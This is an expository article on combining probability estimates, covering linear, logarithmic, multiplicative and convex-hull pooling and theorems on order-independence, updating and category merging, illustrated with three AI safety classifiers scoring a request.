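# Combining Probability Estimates from Several Models: Linear Pooling, Convex-Hull Pooling and Their Guarantees

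## What it means to pool probability estimates

Probability pooling, also known as opinion pooling or forecast aggregation, combines several probability estimates for the same event into one probability or one range of probabilities. The estimates can come from people, such as the experts on a climate panel, or from models. Suppose three safety classifiers, programs that screen the messages users send to an AI system, each estimate the probability that a request is harmful. Classifier A gives 0.02, B gives 0.10 and C gives 0.60. The operator must use these three estimates to decide whether to answer the request or block it.

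Common pooling rules give very different results here. An equal-weight average gives 0.24. An average of the log odds, a scale explained below, gives about 0.13. Multiplying the probabilities and rescaling gives about 0.003, and a rule that keeps every possible weighted average gives the range from 0.02 to 0.60. The three estimates being pooled do not by themselves determine which result is best. Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, call aggregation an ill-posed problem because the right answer depends on how the sources of information interact, which the person pooling them usually doesn't know.

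### The four rules

Pooling starts with a finite list of outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. A probability function gives each outcome a number between zero and one, and the numbers sum to one. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes. If the only outcomes are harmful and harmless, a single number p determines the whole function, since the other probability must be 1 − p. Each classifier or person that supplies a probability function is a member of the pool. The members' functions are P₁, …, Pₙ, and their nonnegative weights are w₁, …, wₙ. The definitions below follow two surveys, *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) and *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025).

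The linear pool is a weighted average, with weights that sum to one:

P(x) = w₁P₁(x) + … + wₙPₙ(x), for every outcome x.

With equal weights, the three classifiers' pooled estimate is (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.60)/3 = 0.24. An operator who trusts classifier C half as much as each of the others could use weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which give 0.168.

The logarithmic pool replaces the average by a weighted geometric mean. The weights again sum to one:

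P(x) = c · P₁(x)^w₁ · … · Pₙ(x)^wₙ.

The constant c rescales the geometric means so that they sum to one. For the three classifiers, the geometric mean is 0.106 for "harmful" and 0.707 for "harmless". Dividing 0.106 by their sum, 0.813, gives a pooled probability of 0.13 for "harmful".

The multiplicative pool has the same formula, but its exponents need not sum to one. If every exponent is one, the products are 0.0012 for "harmful" and 0.3528 for "harmless", and rescaling gives "harmful" a probability of 0.0034. This is well below the lowest of the three reports, which cannot happen with a linear pool.

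The convex-hull pool returns a set of probability functions:

C = { w₁P₁ + … + wₙPₙ : all non-negative weights that sum to one }.

The convex hull contains the linear pool for every choice of weights, including those that give all the weight to one member. For a single event, the set is the interval from the lowest report to the highest. Its endpoints are the event's lower and upper probabilities, here 0.02 and 0.60.

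With more than two outcomes, the convex hull of the forecasts gives more information than the separate intervals for each outcome. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, uses two weather forecasts over sun, cloud and rain: (60%, 36%, 4%) and (75%, 5%, 20%). Their hull is the straight line between those two points. The forecast (60%, 20%, 20%) lies within the interval for each kind of weather, but it is outside the hull because no weighted average of the two forecasts produces it. The equal-weight logarithmic pool, (75%, 15%, 10%), is also outside the hull. So with more than two outcomes, a logarithmic pool may not match any linear pool of the same forecasts.

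### Odds and evidence

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.10 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. For a yes/no event, the logarithmic pool averages the natural logarithms of the members' odds and converts the result back to a probability. The log odds of the three classifiers are −3.89, −2.20 and 0.41. Their mean is −1.89, which corresponds to a probability of 0.13. The multiplicative pool with exponents of one adds the log odds instead of averaging them. The sum is −5.68, which corresponds to a probability of 0.0034.

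Log odds matter because of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence. After learning E, the new probability of X is P(X and E)/P(E), the old probability of X given E. Equivalently, the new odds of X are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of E if X is true divided by its probability if X is false. Neyman gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that comes up positive ten times as often for the sick as for the healthy. A positive result multiplies the odds of having the disease by ten, which raises the probability to about 1%. Taking logs turns this multiplication into addition, so a given piece of evidence changes the log odds by the same amount whatever the starting probability.

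The logarithmic and multiplicative pools can be interpreted as ways of combining evidence. Suppose the members began from a shared prior (a probability held before seeing the evidence). The logarithmic pool averages their log odds, which gives the belief of an imaginary observer whose evidence was as strong as the members' evidence on average. The multiplicative pool adds up their evidence, which is correct if the pieces are independent once the outcome is fixed, but counts the same evidence several times if the members all saw the same thing.

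Anyone who multiplies classifier outputs without correcting for the prior is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that half of all requests are harmful. If the true rate is one in ten, classifier B's report of 0.10 is no evidence either way, classifier A's 0.02 is evidence of harmlessness, and classifier C's 0.60 multiplies the odds of harm by 13.5. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by the three likelihood ratios gives a probability of harm of about 0.22, instead of the 0.003 given by the plain product. Neyman calls this version, which pools the changes from the prior, the generalised logarithmic pool. Dietrich and List allow the same correction by including one more fixed probability function in the product.

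### A report of zero

If classifier A reports exactly 0 instead of 0.02, the linear pool falls only from 0.24 to 0.233. The logarithmic pool falls from 0.13 to zero because a product with a zero factor is zero, and it would stay at zero however high the other two reports were. In both the logarithmic and the multiplicative pool, a zero from any member with a positive exponent therefore makes the result zero. The linear pool is zero only if every member with positive weight reports zero. The convex-hull pool's lower end becomes zero, and its upper end stays at 0.60.

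Allard and colleagues call the veto the "0/1 forcing property". They find it convenient in geology, where certain layers of sediment never follow certain others and a model should respect that. They also note that it fails when one source gives an event probability 0 and another gives it probability 1, because every outcome then has a zero in its product and no rescaling can make the results sum to one. Dietrich and List's definition avoids the problem by admitting only members that give every outcome a positive probability.

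Allard and colleagues suggest confining reports to an interval such as 0.001 to 0.999. This removes the deadlock, but the pooled estimate then depends heavily on the limit, which is an engineering choice. Raising classifier A's zero to 0.001 gives a logarithmic pool of 0.052 for the three classifiers. A limit of 0.0001 roughly halves it, to 0.025. Exact zeros can also arise by accident, when low-precision arithmetic rounds a very small output down.

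Whether the veto is a strength depends on why the report is low. Neyman imagines a monster under one of three beds. One expert has looked under bed 1, found nothing, and reports (0.04%, 49.98%, 49.98%). The other has looked under bed 2, found nothing, and reports (49.98%, 0.04%, 49.98%). The monster is almost certainly under bed 3, and the logarithmic pool gives that bed 94.6%. The linear pool gives it only 49.98% and leaves about 25% on each of the two beds already checked. The experts' low numbers reflect what they saw, but a classifier might give a harmful request a near-zero probability of being harmful because its training data contained nothing similar, and the logarithmic pool would treat that number the same way.

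### Scores and calibration

Two measures of error are standard for comparing pools on real cases. For a yes/no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. (Some authors sum over both outcomes, which doubles the figure.) The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better for both. The pooled answers for the three classifiers would score as follows.

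| Pool | Probability of harm | Brier score if harmful | Brier score if harmless | Log loss if harmful | Log loss if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 1.43 | 0.27 |
| Logarithmic | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| Multiplicative, exponents of one | 0.003 | 0.99 | 0.00001 | 5.69 | 0.003 |

The Brier score never exceeds 1, so it scores probabilities of 0.003 and 0.0003 almost the same when the request turns out to be harmful. Log loss has no upper limit, and it is infinite when an event given zero probability happens. Because a zero from any member vetoes the other estimates in a logarithmic pool, one mistaken zero gives the whole pool an infinite loss.

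Both measures are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probabilities. A simple scoring rule can easily lack this property. In Neyman's example, a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, and she is paid the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. She earns 0.54 on average if she reports her beliefs, but 0.70 if she reports that sun is certain.

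The choice of score also bears on the choice of pool, as Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) showed in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*. For any forecast, there is a gap between the reward if the event happens and the reward if it does not. Their method averages the members' gaps and finds the single forecast that has that average gap. Under the Brier score the gap is linear in the reported probability, so this forecast is the linear pool; under the log score the gap is the log odds, so it is the logarithmic pool. An operator who regards 0.01 and 0.001 as practically the same has a reason to prefer the linear pool, and one who cares about the factor of ten between them has a reason to prefer the logarithmic pool.

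The table has no row for the convex hull because there is no agreed way to score a set of probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew report a series of impossibility results. Under any candidate measure, some sets score worse than an alternative by their own standard, so no measure has a property quite like properness.

Calibration describes a member's estimates over many cases rather than its score on any one. A member is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability p, the event happens in a fraction p of them. If classifier B is calibrated, about 100 of every 1,000 requests that it rates at 0.10 are harmful. A classifier that gave every request the overall rate of harm would also be calibrated, but it could not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A pool of calibrated members is not necessarily calibrated, and averages of calibrated forecasts tend to be underconfident.

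### Prices, ranges and decisions

A probability can also serve as a price. Imagine a ticket that pays 1 if the request is harmful and nothing otherwise. By classifier A's probability the ticket is worth 0.02, and by classifier C's it is worth 0.60. If the group trades at the linear pool's price of 0.24, a buyer loses 0.22 on average by classifier A's reckoning, and a seller loses 0.36 by classifier C's. The hull supplies two prices. Elkin and Pettigrew, who follow the statistician Peter Walley here, read the lower probability as the most that the group will pay for the ticket and the upper probability as the least that it will accept for one. At prices between 0.02 and 0.60 the group does not trade. (The word "regret" has two senses in this literature: a loss that a member expects in advance by its own probabilities, as here, and a shortfall against the best member or the best weights, counted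 after the outcomes are in.)

The range 0.02 to 0.60 can be read in two ways. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985), the philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out that writers had equivocated between these two readings of sets of probabilities. On the first, a precise probability exists, and the set is a margin of error showing how roughly anyone has estimated it. On the second, there is no precise probability to find, and the group suspends judgement among everything in the set. On either reading, the range does not imply that the truth probably lies inside it, because all three classifiers could be wrong in the same direction.

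A single probability is enough to make a decision once the losses are known. Suppose that answering a harmful request has a loss of 4 and blocking a harmless one a loss of 1. If p is the probability that the request is harmful, answering has an expected loss of 4p and blocking 1 − p, so the operator should block whenever p is above 0.2. The operator would therefore block using the linear pool (0.24) but answer using the logarithmic pool (0.13). The hull contains probabilities on both sides of 0.2, so the operator needs a further rule. A cautious operator compares worst cases, which are an expected loss of 2.40 for answering and 0.98 for blocking, and blocks the request. An operator who compares best cases finds 0.08 for answering and 0.40 for blocking, and answers. The operator could also send the request to a human reviewer.

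The cautious rule is vulnerable to a single bad member because the hull has no weights to discount it. Elkin and Pettigrew note that one extreme report can widen the range until it is almost uninformative, such as a range of 0.01 to 0.99. If a faulty classifier returned 0.99 for every request, the cautious operator would block everything.

### Origins and use in AI

The linear pool is usually credited to Stone's *The Opinion Pool* (1961), though some writers trace it to Laplace. Stone studied group decisions, and his theorems give conditions that guarantee that acting on the pool does at least as well as acting on the opinion of the worst-placed member. By 1986, the subject had enough results for Genest and Zidek to publish an annotated bibliography in *Combining Probability Distributions*. The case for the hull as a form of consensus comes from Levi's *Consensus as shared agreement and outcome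 of inquiry* (1985). As Elkin and Pettigrew present his view, people who disagree may have no uniquely rational set of weights, so they should treat every weighted average as a live possibility until further inquiry resolves the conflict. Stewart and Quintana later worked out which formal requirements this approach meets in *Probabilistic opinion pooling with imprecise probabilities*.

The same problem arises in machine learning when engineers combine several networks into an ensemble. One of Neyman's examples is three image classifiers that each give a probability distribution over a thousand animals. Pooling has more serious consequences with safety classifiers, because the pooled number decides whether a request goes through, usually without anyone looking at the disagreement behind it. Developers also train AI systems using reward models, which are networks that score a system's answers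 for how well people would like them. Training pushes the system towards answers that the pooled reward model scores highly, including those that score well only because the reward models share a mistake. Members of either kind of ensemble often learn from the same data, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it looks, and their outputs are not always calibrated.

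## Proofs about order: members, stages, updates and categories

An operator who pools the three safety classifiers' estimates of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.60 makes several choices of order, often without noticing. The program reads the estimates in some sequence, and it may merge two of them before the third classifier has finished. Evidence about the user may arrive before or after pooling. The operator may add up each classifier's probabilities for several kinds of harm and pool the totals, or pool the probabilities for each kind and add up the results. If the final probability depends on these choices, two operators with the same classifiers and evidence can reach different decisions. A pooling rule can give the same result whichever way one choice is made and still be affected by another, so each choice needs its own proof.

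### Permuting the members

A pooling rule is symmetric if shuffling the members leaves its result unchanged. Linear and logarithmic pools with equal weights are symmetric, and so is the multiplicative pool with equal exponents, because the order of terms does not change a sum or a product. The convex hull has no weights, so it is always symmetric.

When weights are unequal, each weight has to stay with its member. With the earlier weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the linear pool is 0.168. If the program assigns weights by list position and the list arrives in reverse order, C's weight rises to 0.4, A's falls to 0.2, and the pool becomes 0.284. An operator who blocks requests above 0.2 would answer the request with the correct weights but block it with the reversed ones. The same mistake moves the logarithmic pool from 0.087 to 0.183. Storing each weight with the model's name prevents this error.

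### Merging in stages

Suppose the operator averages A's 0.02 with B's 0.10 and later averages the result, 0.06, with C's 0.60, which gives 0.33. If B and C come first, their average is 0.35, and averaging that with A's 0.02 gives 0.185. A single average of all three gives 0.24. The results differ because each merge halves the weight of everything already in the pool. The last classifier added always has a weight of one half, and in a chain of ten the first two end up with 1/512 each. The logarithmic pool has the same defect. Merging in pairs with equal weights gives 0.21 when C comes last and 0.084 when A comes last, while pooling all three at once gives 0.13.

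Carrying a count of members repairs both rules. The program stores a pooled probability p together with the number k of members behind it. To merge this with a probability q that has m members behind it, the program computes

(kp + mq)/(k + m), with a new count of k + m.

Merging 0.06 (two members) with 0.60 (one member) then gives (0.12 + 0.60)/3 = 0.24. The numerator and denominator are both running totals, so any order or grouping gives the same answer. For unequal weights, the program stores the total weight instead of the count, and for the logarithmic pool it averages log odds instead of probabilities. The multiplicative pool with exponents of one only adds log odds, so no count is necessary. If the members share a prior, each merge must also subtract the prior's log odds once.

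The convex hull is the same whatever order the members are merged in, without any correction. The smallest convex set that contains A, B and C must contain the hull of A and B, so building that hull first doesn't change the result. In the example, merging [0.02, 0.10] with 0.60 gives [0.02, 0.60], and every other order gives the same interval. When the members are themselves groups, Stewart and Quintana suggest pooling them by taking the convex hull of the union of the groups' sets. The hull also stays the same if one classifier enters by two routes, although a count of members would include it twice.

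The interval ignores how many models give each estimate, so nine classifiers at 0.10 and one at 0.60 give the same interval as one classifier at each value. Stewart and Quintana quote Robert Nau's objection that a union of opinions can only grow as more experts join, although a larger pool should at least sometimes be more precise. They reply that this kind of pooling is meant to find common ground, which shrinks as more people join, and that new evidence should narrow the range.

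Staged averaging arises in the philosophical debate on peer disagreement, which concerns how a person should respond when someone equally likely to be right disagrees. Conciliatory views hold that the person should move towards the other's opinion, and in the most discussed version both adopt the average of their two probabilities. Gardiner, in *The Commutativity of Evidence*, objects that the result then depends on whom one meets first. For example, Anna gives probability 0.5 to the proposition that the local cinema is showing *The Hobbit*, while her friends Beccy and Claire give it 0.1 and 0.9. If Anna meets Beccy and then Claire, she moves to 0.3 and then to 0.6. If she meets Claire first, she moves to 0.7 and then to 0.4. Giving her own view double weight at each meeting narrows the gap but doesn't remove it, since she ends at 0.54 if she meets Beccy first and 0.46 if she meets Claire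 first.

Gardiner considers several replies. A defender of splitting the difference could deny that the order of evidence should be irrelevant, but that would seriously weaken a view whose main attraction is common sense. A defender could also argue that Anna's evidence differs between the two cases because she meets disagreements of different sizes. But in both cases she meets one gap of 0.4 and one of 0.6, which hardly explains why her final opinions fall on opposite sides of one half.

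The most promising reply is that Anna should weight her current view by the number of people already blended into it. Gardiner grants that this count restores order-independence but objects that Anna would need to find out how many people Claire had consulted and who they were. Otherwise, if two advisers had both spoken to the same third person, Anna would include that person's opinion twice. Gardiner concludes that the repaired view is remote from how people form opinions. This objection is weaker for a program, which can easily store counts and names. However, the program still has no record of hidden overlap, for example when one classifier learned from another's outputs.

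### Updating on shared evidence

Suppose the operator learns that a request comes from an account with a history of fraud, and that such a history is twice as common behind harmful requests as behind harmless ones. The operator can update each classifier's estimate and then pool, or pool and then update. A rule is externally Bayesian if both routes always lead to the same result. In symbols, let L(x) be the likelihood of the evidence if outcome x is true. Bayes' rule turns a member's function P into

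Pᴸ(x) = P(x)L(x) / [the sum of P(y)L(y) over all outcomes y],

and external Bayesianity requires that, for a pooling rule F,

F(P₁ᴸ, …, Pₙᴸ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)ᴸ.

The members may assign different probabilities to the outcomes, but they must use the same likelihoods. When the three classifiers have equal weights, the fraud history has these effects.

| Pool | Before the evidence | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
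|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Logarithmic | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Multiplicative, exponents of one | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.026 |
| Convex hull | 0.02 to 0.60 | 0.04 to 0.75 | 0.04 to 0.75 |

Stewart and Ojea Quintana's *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning* collects the reasons for wanting the two routes to agree. The statistician Albert Madansky, who introduced the criterion in 1964, wanted outsiders to be able to see the group's decisions as those of a single Bayesian agent. If the routes disagree, someone who controls when information comes out can also manipulate the group by choosing the order that suits them. There is also a betting argument, in which a bookmaker exploits the gap between the two routes. Elkin and Pettigrew add a legal example, in which a company is liable if its board gave a high enough probability to an injury. If the two routes put the board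 on different sides of the threshold, neither figure is a good basis for holding the company liable.

#### Madansky's theorem and Raiffa's weights

The linear pool's failure has a simple formula. Take two members P and Q with weights w and 1 − w, an event X and evidence E. Pooling and then updating gives a probability for X that exceeds the result of updating and then pooling by

w(1 − w) · [P(E) − Q(E)] · [P(X given E) − Q(X given E)] / [wP(E) + (1 − w)Q(E)].

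This difference is zero only if one member has all the weight, the members agree on how likely the evidence was, or they agree on X once they have the evidence. This is Madansky's theorem for two members, as Elkin and Pettigrew state it. Members will usually disagree on both probabilities for some event and some piece of evidence, so a linear pool with fixed weights always commutes with updating only if one member has all the weight.

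Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, showed in 1968 which change of weights removes the gap. The operator multiplies each member's weight by the probability that the member gave to the evidence, and rescales:

new wᵢ = wᵢPᵢ(E) / [w₁P₁(E) + … + wₙPₙ(E)].

In the fraud example, these probabilities are in the ratio 1.02 to 1.10 to 1.60, so equal weights become 0.27, 0.30 and 0.43. Pooling the updated estimates with the new weights gives 0.39, the same as pooling first and then updating. The operator needs only the members' reports and the shared likelihoods.

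Elkin and Pettigrew use this result to question whether external Bayesianity is desirable. In their example, Daniel and Fang, who are equally expert, are at a horse race. Daniel thought it very likely that a particular horse won yesterday, and Fang thought it very unlikely. They then read in the newspaper that the horse did win. Daniel now has the better record, so it seems natural to give him more weight in predicting today's race, and Raiffa's formula does so. On this reading, the linear pool expresses uncertainty about which member to trust, and evidence about the world is also evidence about the members. Repeating the step over many cases is one way to learn weights from outcomes. The argument supports linear pools whose weights change. If an operator keeps the weights fixed, pooling before updating and updating before pooling can still give different answers, and the operator has to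 choose between them.

#### The dispute over equal weight

Wilson (2009), in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, used the same gap to argue against the philosopher Adam Elga's "equal weight view" of disagreement. Gardiner's problem concerns the order in which people meet, whereas Wilson's concerns the order of a meeting and a piece of ordinary evidence. Suppose two people know that a coin is either fair or certain to land heads. One gives 0.8 to the biased hypothesis and the other 0.2. If they first split the difference, they agree on 0.5, and seeing the coin land heads raises this to 0.667. If they see the toss first, they move to 0.889 and 0.333, which average to 0.611. The gap grows with the disagreement. Starting from 0.99 and 0.01, they reach about 0.51 if they see the toss first, but still 0.667 if they split the difference first.

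Wilson adds that if two people learn of the toss and of their disagreement at the same moment, there is no order to follow, and the view does not determine what they should believe. Learning of a disagreement can even be the relevant evidence, as when the question is how many things the two people disagree about. One could average the results of the two orders or always use the same order, but Wilson regards both as ad hoc without some independent reason.

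Weber (2021), in *Conciliatory Views on Peer Disagreement and the Order of Evidence Acquisition*, argues that peers should usually exchange views after updating on the other evidence. In Weber's example, two detectives assess whether the butler is the murderer. Their averaged probability is 5/8 if they update on a witness's statement before averaging, and 3/5 if they average first. Weber argues that a peer's disagreement, unlike a witness's statement, casts doubt on how one weighed the evidence one already had. If the detectives exchange views last, the exchange also covers how each of them weighed the new statement. The order can be reversed when the later step is only a calculation, such as combining two propositions that both people regard as independent. Weber ultimately recommends that peers who disagree suspend judgement, and models this with a set of probabilities instead of an average.

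Raiffa's weights would have removed the gap in both examples. The two people with the coin gave heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, so their weights after the toss should be 0.6 and 0.4, and the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.889 + 0.4 × 0.333 = 0.667. For the detectives the new weights are again 0.6 and 0.4, and the result is 3/5 in either order. The gap comes from averaging with weights that stay equal after the evidence. Someone who holds that peers deserve equal weight both before and after the evidence cannot adjust the weights this way, so the examples count against the equal weight view in particular.

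#### Why the logarithmic pool and the hull commute

For a yes/no event, shared evidence adds the same amount to every member's log odds. The average of the log odds rises by that amount too, as it would if the pool were updated directly. With more outcomes, the weighted geometric mean of the updated functions contains the factor L(x) raised to the power w₁ + … + wₙ. The weights sum to one, so this factor is L(x), and rescaling removes the remaining constant factors. *Composite Bayesian inference* (Roche, 2019) cites a theorem by Christian Genest and colleagues about rules that, apart from the final rescaling, compute each outcome's pooled probability from the members' probabilities for that outcome. Among these rules, only the logarithmic pool with weights summing to one is externally Bayesian.

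The multiplicative pool with exponents of one raises L(x) to the power n. In the table it counts the fraud history three times, once for each classifier. Elkin and Pettigrew still list all multiplicative rules as externally Bayesian, because their definition covers only evidence that is already an event on the members' list of outcomes. If each classifier gave probabilities to four outcomes (harmful or harmless, with or without a fraud history), learning of the history would rule out two of them, and both routes would give 0.026. An operator whose classifiers report only "harmful" or "harmless" cannot rely on this agreement.

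Stewart and Quintana prove that the hull is externally Bayesian, and their proof uses the same reweighting as Raiffa's. Updating a set of probability functions means updating every function in it. When a weighted average in the hull is updated, the result is a weighted average of the updated members, with each weight multiplied by the member's probability for the evidence and then rescaled. The result therefore lies in the hull of the updated members. Conversely, dividing the weights by the same factors and rescaling leads back from any point in the new hull to a point in the old one. Updating changes the weights in individual averages, but the hull contains the averages for all weights, so pooling before or after updating gives the same set. The proof requires every member to give the evidence a positive probability.

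Even when pooling and updating commute, an observation can widen the range of probabilities whatever its result, which statisticians call dilation. Suppose two classifiers each give a request a probability of 0.5 of being harmful. For the first, the presence of a certain phrase raises this to 0.9 and its absence lowers it to 0.1. For the second, the effects are reversed. Both give the phrase a probability of 0.5 of appearing. Before anyone checks for the phrase, the hull gives "harmful" a probability of 0.5. Afterwards it gives a range of 0.1 to 0.9, whether the phrase is there or not.

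### Evidence that only one member has

When only one member updates, the hull can depend on whether the group pools before or after the update. Stewart and Quintana prove this with two members who have identical probability functions. In the coin example, suppose both people give the biased hypothesis 0.5 and only one of them sees the coin land heads. That person's probability rises to 0.667, and the hull becomes the interval from 0.5 to 0.667. If the group as a whole had learned the result, the hull would be the single value 0.667.

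The equal-weight linear pool gives 0.583 here and the logarithmic pool 0.586, so both reflect only about half of the evidence. The multiplicative pool with exponents of one gives 0.667. Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved that multiplicative pools are the only single-valued rules that always agree with updating the whole group on one member's evidence. This agreement requires each exponent to be one, whereas commuting with a shared likelihood requires the exponents to sum to one. No multiplicative rule with two or more members can meet both conditions, so an operator has to know which members have seen which evidence.

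Stewart and Quintana call the hull's failure a feature because their aim is consensus, and information that only one member has is not yet common ground. Once the other members have examined it, all of them can update and the hull will move. This is reasonable for a panel of scientists at the start of an inquiry, but less convincing for an operator with three classifiers, only one of which can read images. The other two will never process the image, so the hull will keep including their uninformed estimates.

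### Merging categories

Safety classifiers often distinguish several kinds of harm. Suppose two classifiers both give "harmless" a probability of 0.5. The first gives fraud 1/6 and violence 1/3, and the second gives fraud 1/3 and violence 1/6. If the operator merges the two kinds of harm first, both classifiers report 0.5 for "harmful", and any linear or logarithmic pool returns 0.5. If the operator pools the three categories first, the linear pool still gives "harmless" 0.5. In the equal-weight logarithmic pool, the geometric means are 0.5 for "harmless" and 0.236 for each kind of harm, and rescaling them gives "harmless" 0.515. (Elkin and Pettigrew use the same numbers for two forecasters who disagree about heavy and light rain.)

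The shift can be much larger. In the last column of the table below, both classifiers still assign 0.5 to "harmless", but one assigns 0.49 to fraud and 0.01 to violence, while the other assigns 0.01 to fraud and 0.49 to violence.

| Pool | Kinds of harm merged first | Split 1/6 and 1/3 | Split 0.49 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic | 0.50 | 0.515 | 0.78 |
| Multiplicative, exponents of one | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
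| Convex hull | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Splitting "harmful" into more kinds can raise the logarithmic pool's probability for "harmless" but never lower it, because the geometric mean of two totals is never smaller than the total of the separate geometric means. Splitting "harmless" has the opposite effect, so whoever chooses the categories can change the pooled probability without changing any classifier.

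A shift of this kind violates Boundedness, the requirement that an event's pooled probability lie between the lowest and the highest report. Elkin and Pettigrew give two arguments for the requirement. The first is that the members' opinions are evidence, and together they support a probability within their range. The second is that empirical work shows people's estimates often fall on both sides of the truth. They also cite a case against the requirement, from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97% confident of a dosage, and an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. Learning this should arguably make the doctor more than 97% confident.

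Whether the rise to 0.78 is defensible depends on why the low reports are low, as in Neyman's example of the monster under the bed. If each classifier has evidence against a different kind of harm, the probability of "harmless" should rise. If the classifiers only differ in where they put the boundary between fraud and violence, the rise is an artefact of the labels.

#### Mennen's objection to averaging log odds

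In *Average probabilities, not log odds*, Alex Mennen points out the same weakness in averaging the log odds of forecasts. Suppose exactly one of three events A, B and C will happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the log odds gives each event 32.5%, so the three add up to only 97.5%. The method also gives "A or B" 67.5%, although its separate probabilities for A and B add up to 65%. The plain average gives each event one third, as would any rule that treats all experts alike and all events alike and makes the three probabilities add up to 100%.

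Commenters replied that a forecaster can rescale the three figures to sum to one, which the logarithmic pool does by definition. Mennen answers that A's probability then depends on which other questions the experts were asked. It is 32.5% if they report only on A and 33.3% if they also report on B and C. The change is always upwards, whatever the experts say about B and C, so it cannot reflect evidence in their answers. This argument is sound and follows from the inequality between geometric means above. Mennen also writes that averaging log odds is never correct, which goes too far. With a fixed list of outcomes, the logarithmic pool returns proper probabilities, and it has the advantage over the linear pool when shared evidence arrives. Several commenters argued that the choice should rest on forecasting records anyway.

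#### The theorem that singles out linear pools

A rule has the marginalization property if merging categories before pooling always gives the same result as merging them afterwards. Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that this property is equivalent to eventwise independence, meaning that the pooled probability of an event depends only on which event it is and on the members' probabilities for it. Marginalization implies eventwise independence because an operator can merge everything into "X" and "not X" before pooling without changing the result for X, and each member's probability for X is then the only number left to use. Stewart and Quintana show that the equivalence also holds for rules that return sets.

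Suppose there are at least three disjoint outcomes and a rule returns one probability function. János Aczél and Carl Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that the rule satisfies eventwise independence, and gives probability zero to every event to which all members give zero, if and only if it is a linear pool with fixed weights.

The condition on zeros excludes rules such as averaging the members' mean with some fixed probability function, which also looks at one event at a time. McConway showed that with this condition the same formula G must apply to every event. The rest of the proof takes two disjoint events with some probability left over for a third. Let the members give them probabilities a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ. Each member gives "one or the other" the sum aᵢ + bᵢ, and the pooled probabilities must add up too:

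G(a₁ + b₁, …, aₙ + bₙ) = G(a₁, …, aₙ) + G(b₁, …, bₙ).

This is a version of Cauchy's functional equation. The only solutions that never give a negative probability are G(a₁, …, aₙ) = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ, with non-negative weights. If every member assigns an event probability 1, the pool must do so too, so the weights sum to one.

### The impossibility and the set-valued answer

With three or more outcomes, linear pools are the only single-valued rules that satisfy eventwise independence and respect unanimous zeros. Madansky's theorem then excludes every linear pool except those that put all the weight on one member. So no single-valued rule commutes with both merging categories and updating, respects unanimity and depends on more than one member.

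The conflict arises because merging categories adds probabilities, while updating depends on their ratios. Evidence that rules out all but two outcomes leaves only the ratio between those two to settle, so a rule that commutes with updating must compute the pooled ratio from the members' ratios alone. Roche calls a version of this property invariance by hypothesis elimination and regards it as essential. The linear pool preserves sums and the logarithmic pool preserves this dependence on ratios, but with three or more outcomes only a dictatorship does both. Elkin and Pettigrew also note that Boundedness and external Bayesianity conflict, which is true under the same restrictions.

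One response is to apply eventwise independence to fewer events. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, argue that the condition is implausible for composite events such as "the economy will grow or atmospheric CO2 causes global warming", because a group would naturally want to settle the probability of each part first. They therefore apply it only to a chosen set of basic events, which they call premises. But if the premises include three mutually exclusive categories that cover all possibilities, such as fraud, violence and harmless, the pool must still be linear on them.

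The hull avoids the impossibility by giving a range for each event instead of a single value. That range depends only on the members' reports for that event, so merging categories before or after pooling makes no difference. If the members all report the same function, the hull is that function. No member can dictate the result, because the set contains every member's function. The hull is also bounded and externally Bayesian. It does not preserve all of the members' shared judgements of independence, but no member regrets in advance the bets made at the hull's two prices. Dietrich and List had suggested that linear pooling is justified procedurally, because it represents the members fairly, while logarithmic pooling is justified epistemically, because it responds properly to evidence. Stewart and Quintana argue that there is no need to choose between the two if a set is an acceptable answer.

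This result is weaker than it may sound. Stewart and Quintana show that a list of the members' functions, without any averages between them, passes the same tests and also preserves independence. The list passes because it combines nothing. They also concede that pooling with sets, in a sense, does not aggregate.

The order problem returns when the operator needs a single number, such as the midpoint of the interval. For Wilson's two people, the midpoint of 0.2 to 0.8 is 0.5, which a toss of heads raises to 0.667. If they see the toss first, the interval is 0.333 to 0.889, and its midpoint is 0.611. The linear pool gives the same two conflicting answers. Acting on the upper end of the interval avoids the problem, because the upper end after updating is the same in either order, but the operator then always follows whichever classifier gives the highest probability.

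### A single yes/no label

The impossibility depends on having at least three disjoint outcomes. Short statements of the theorem often omit this condition, as Elkin and Pettigrew's does. Dietrich and List show that, for any set of events closed under "not" and "or", eventwise independence and respect for unanimity together force linear pooling if there are more than four events, but not if there are exactly four. The four-event case is a single yes/no question, where the events are "harmful", "harmless", the certain event and the impossible one.

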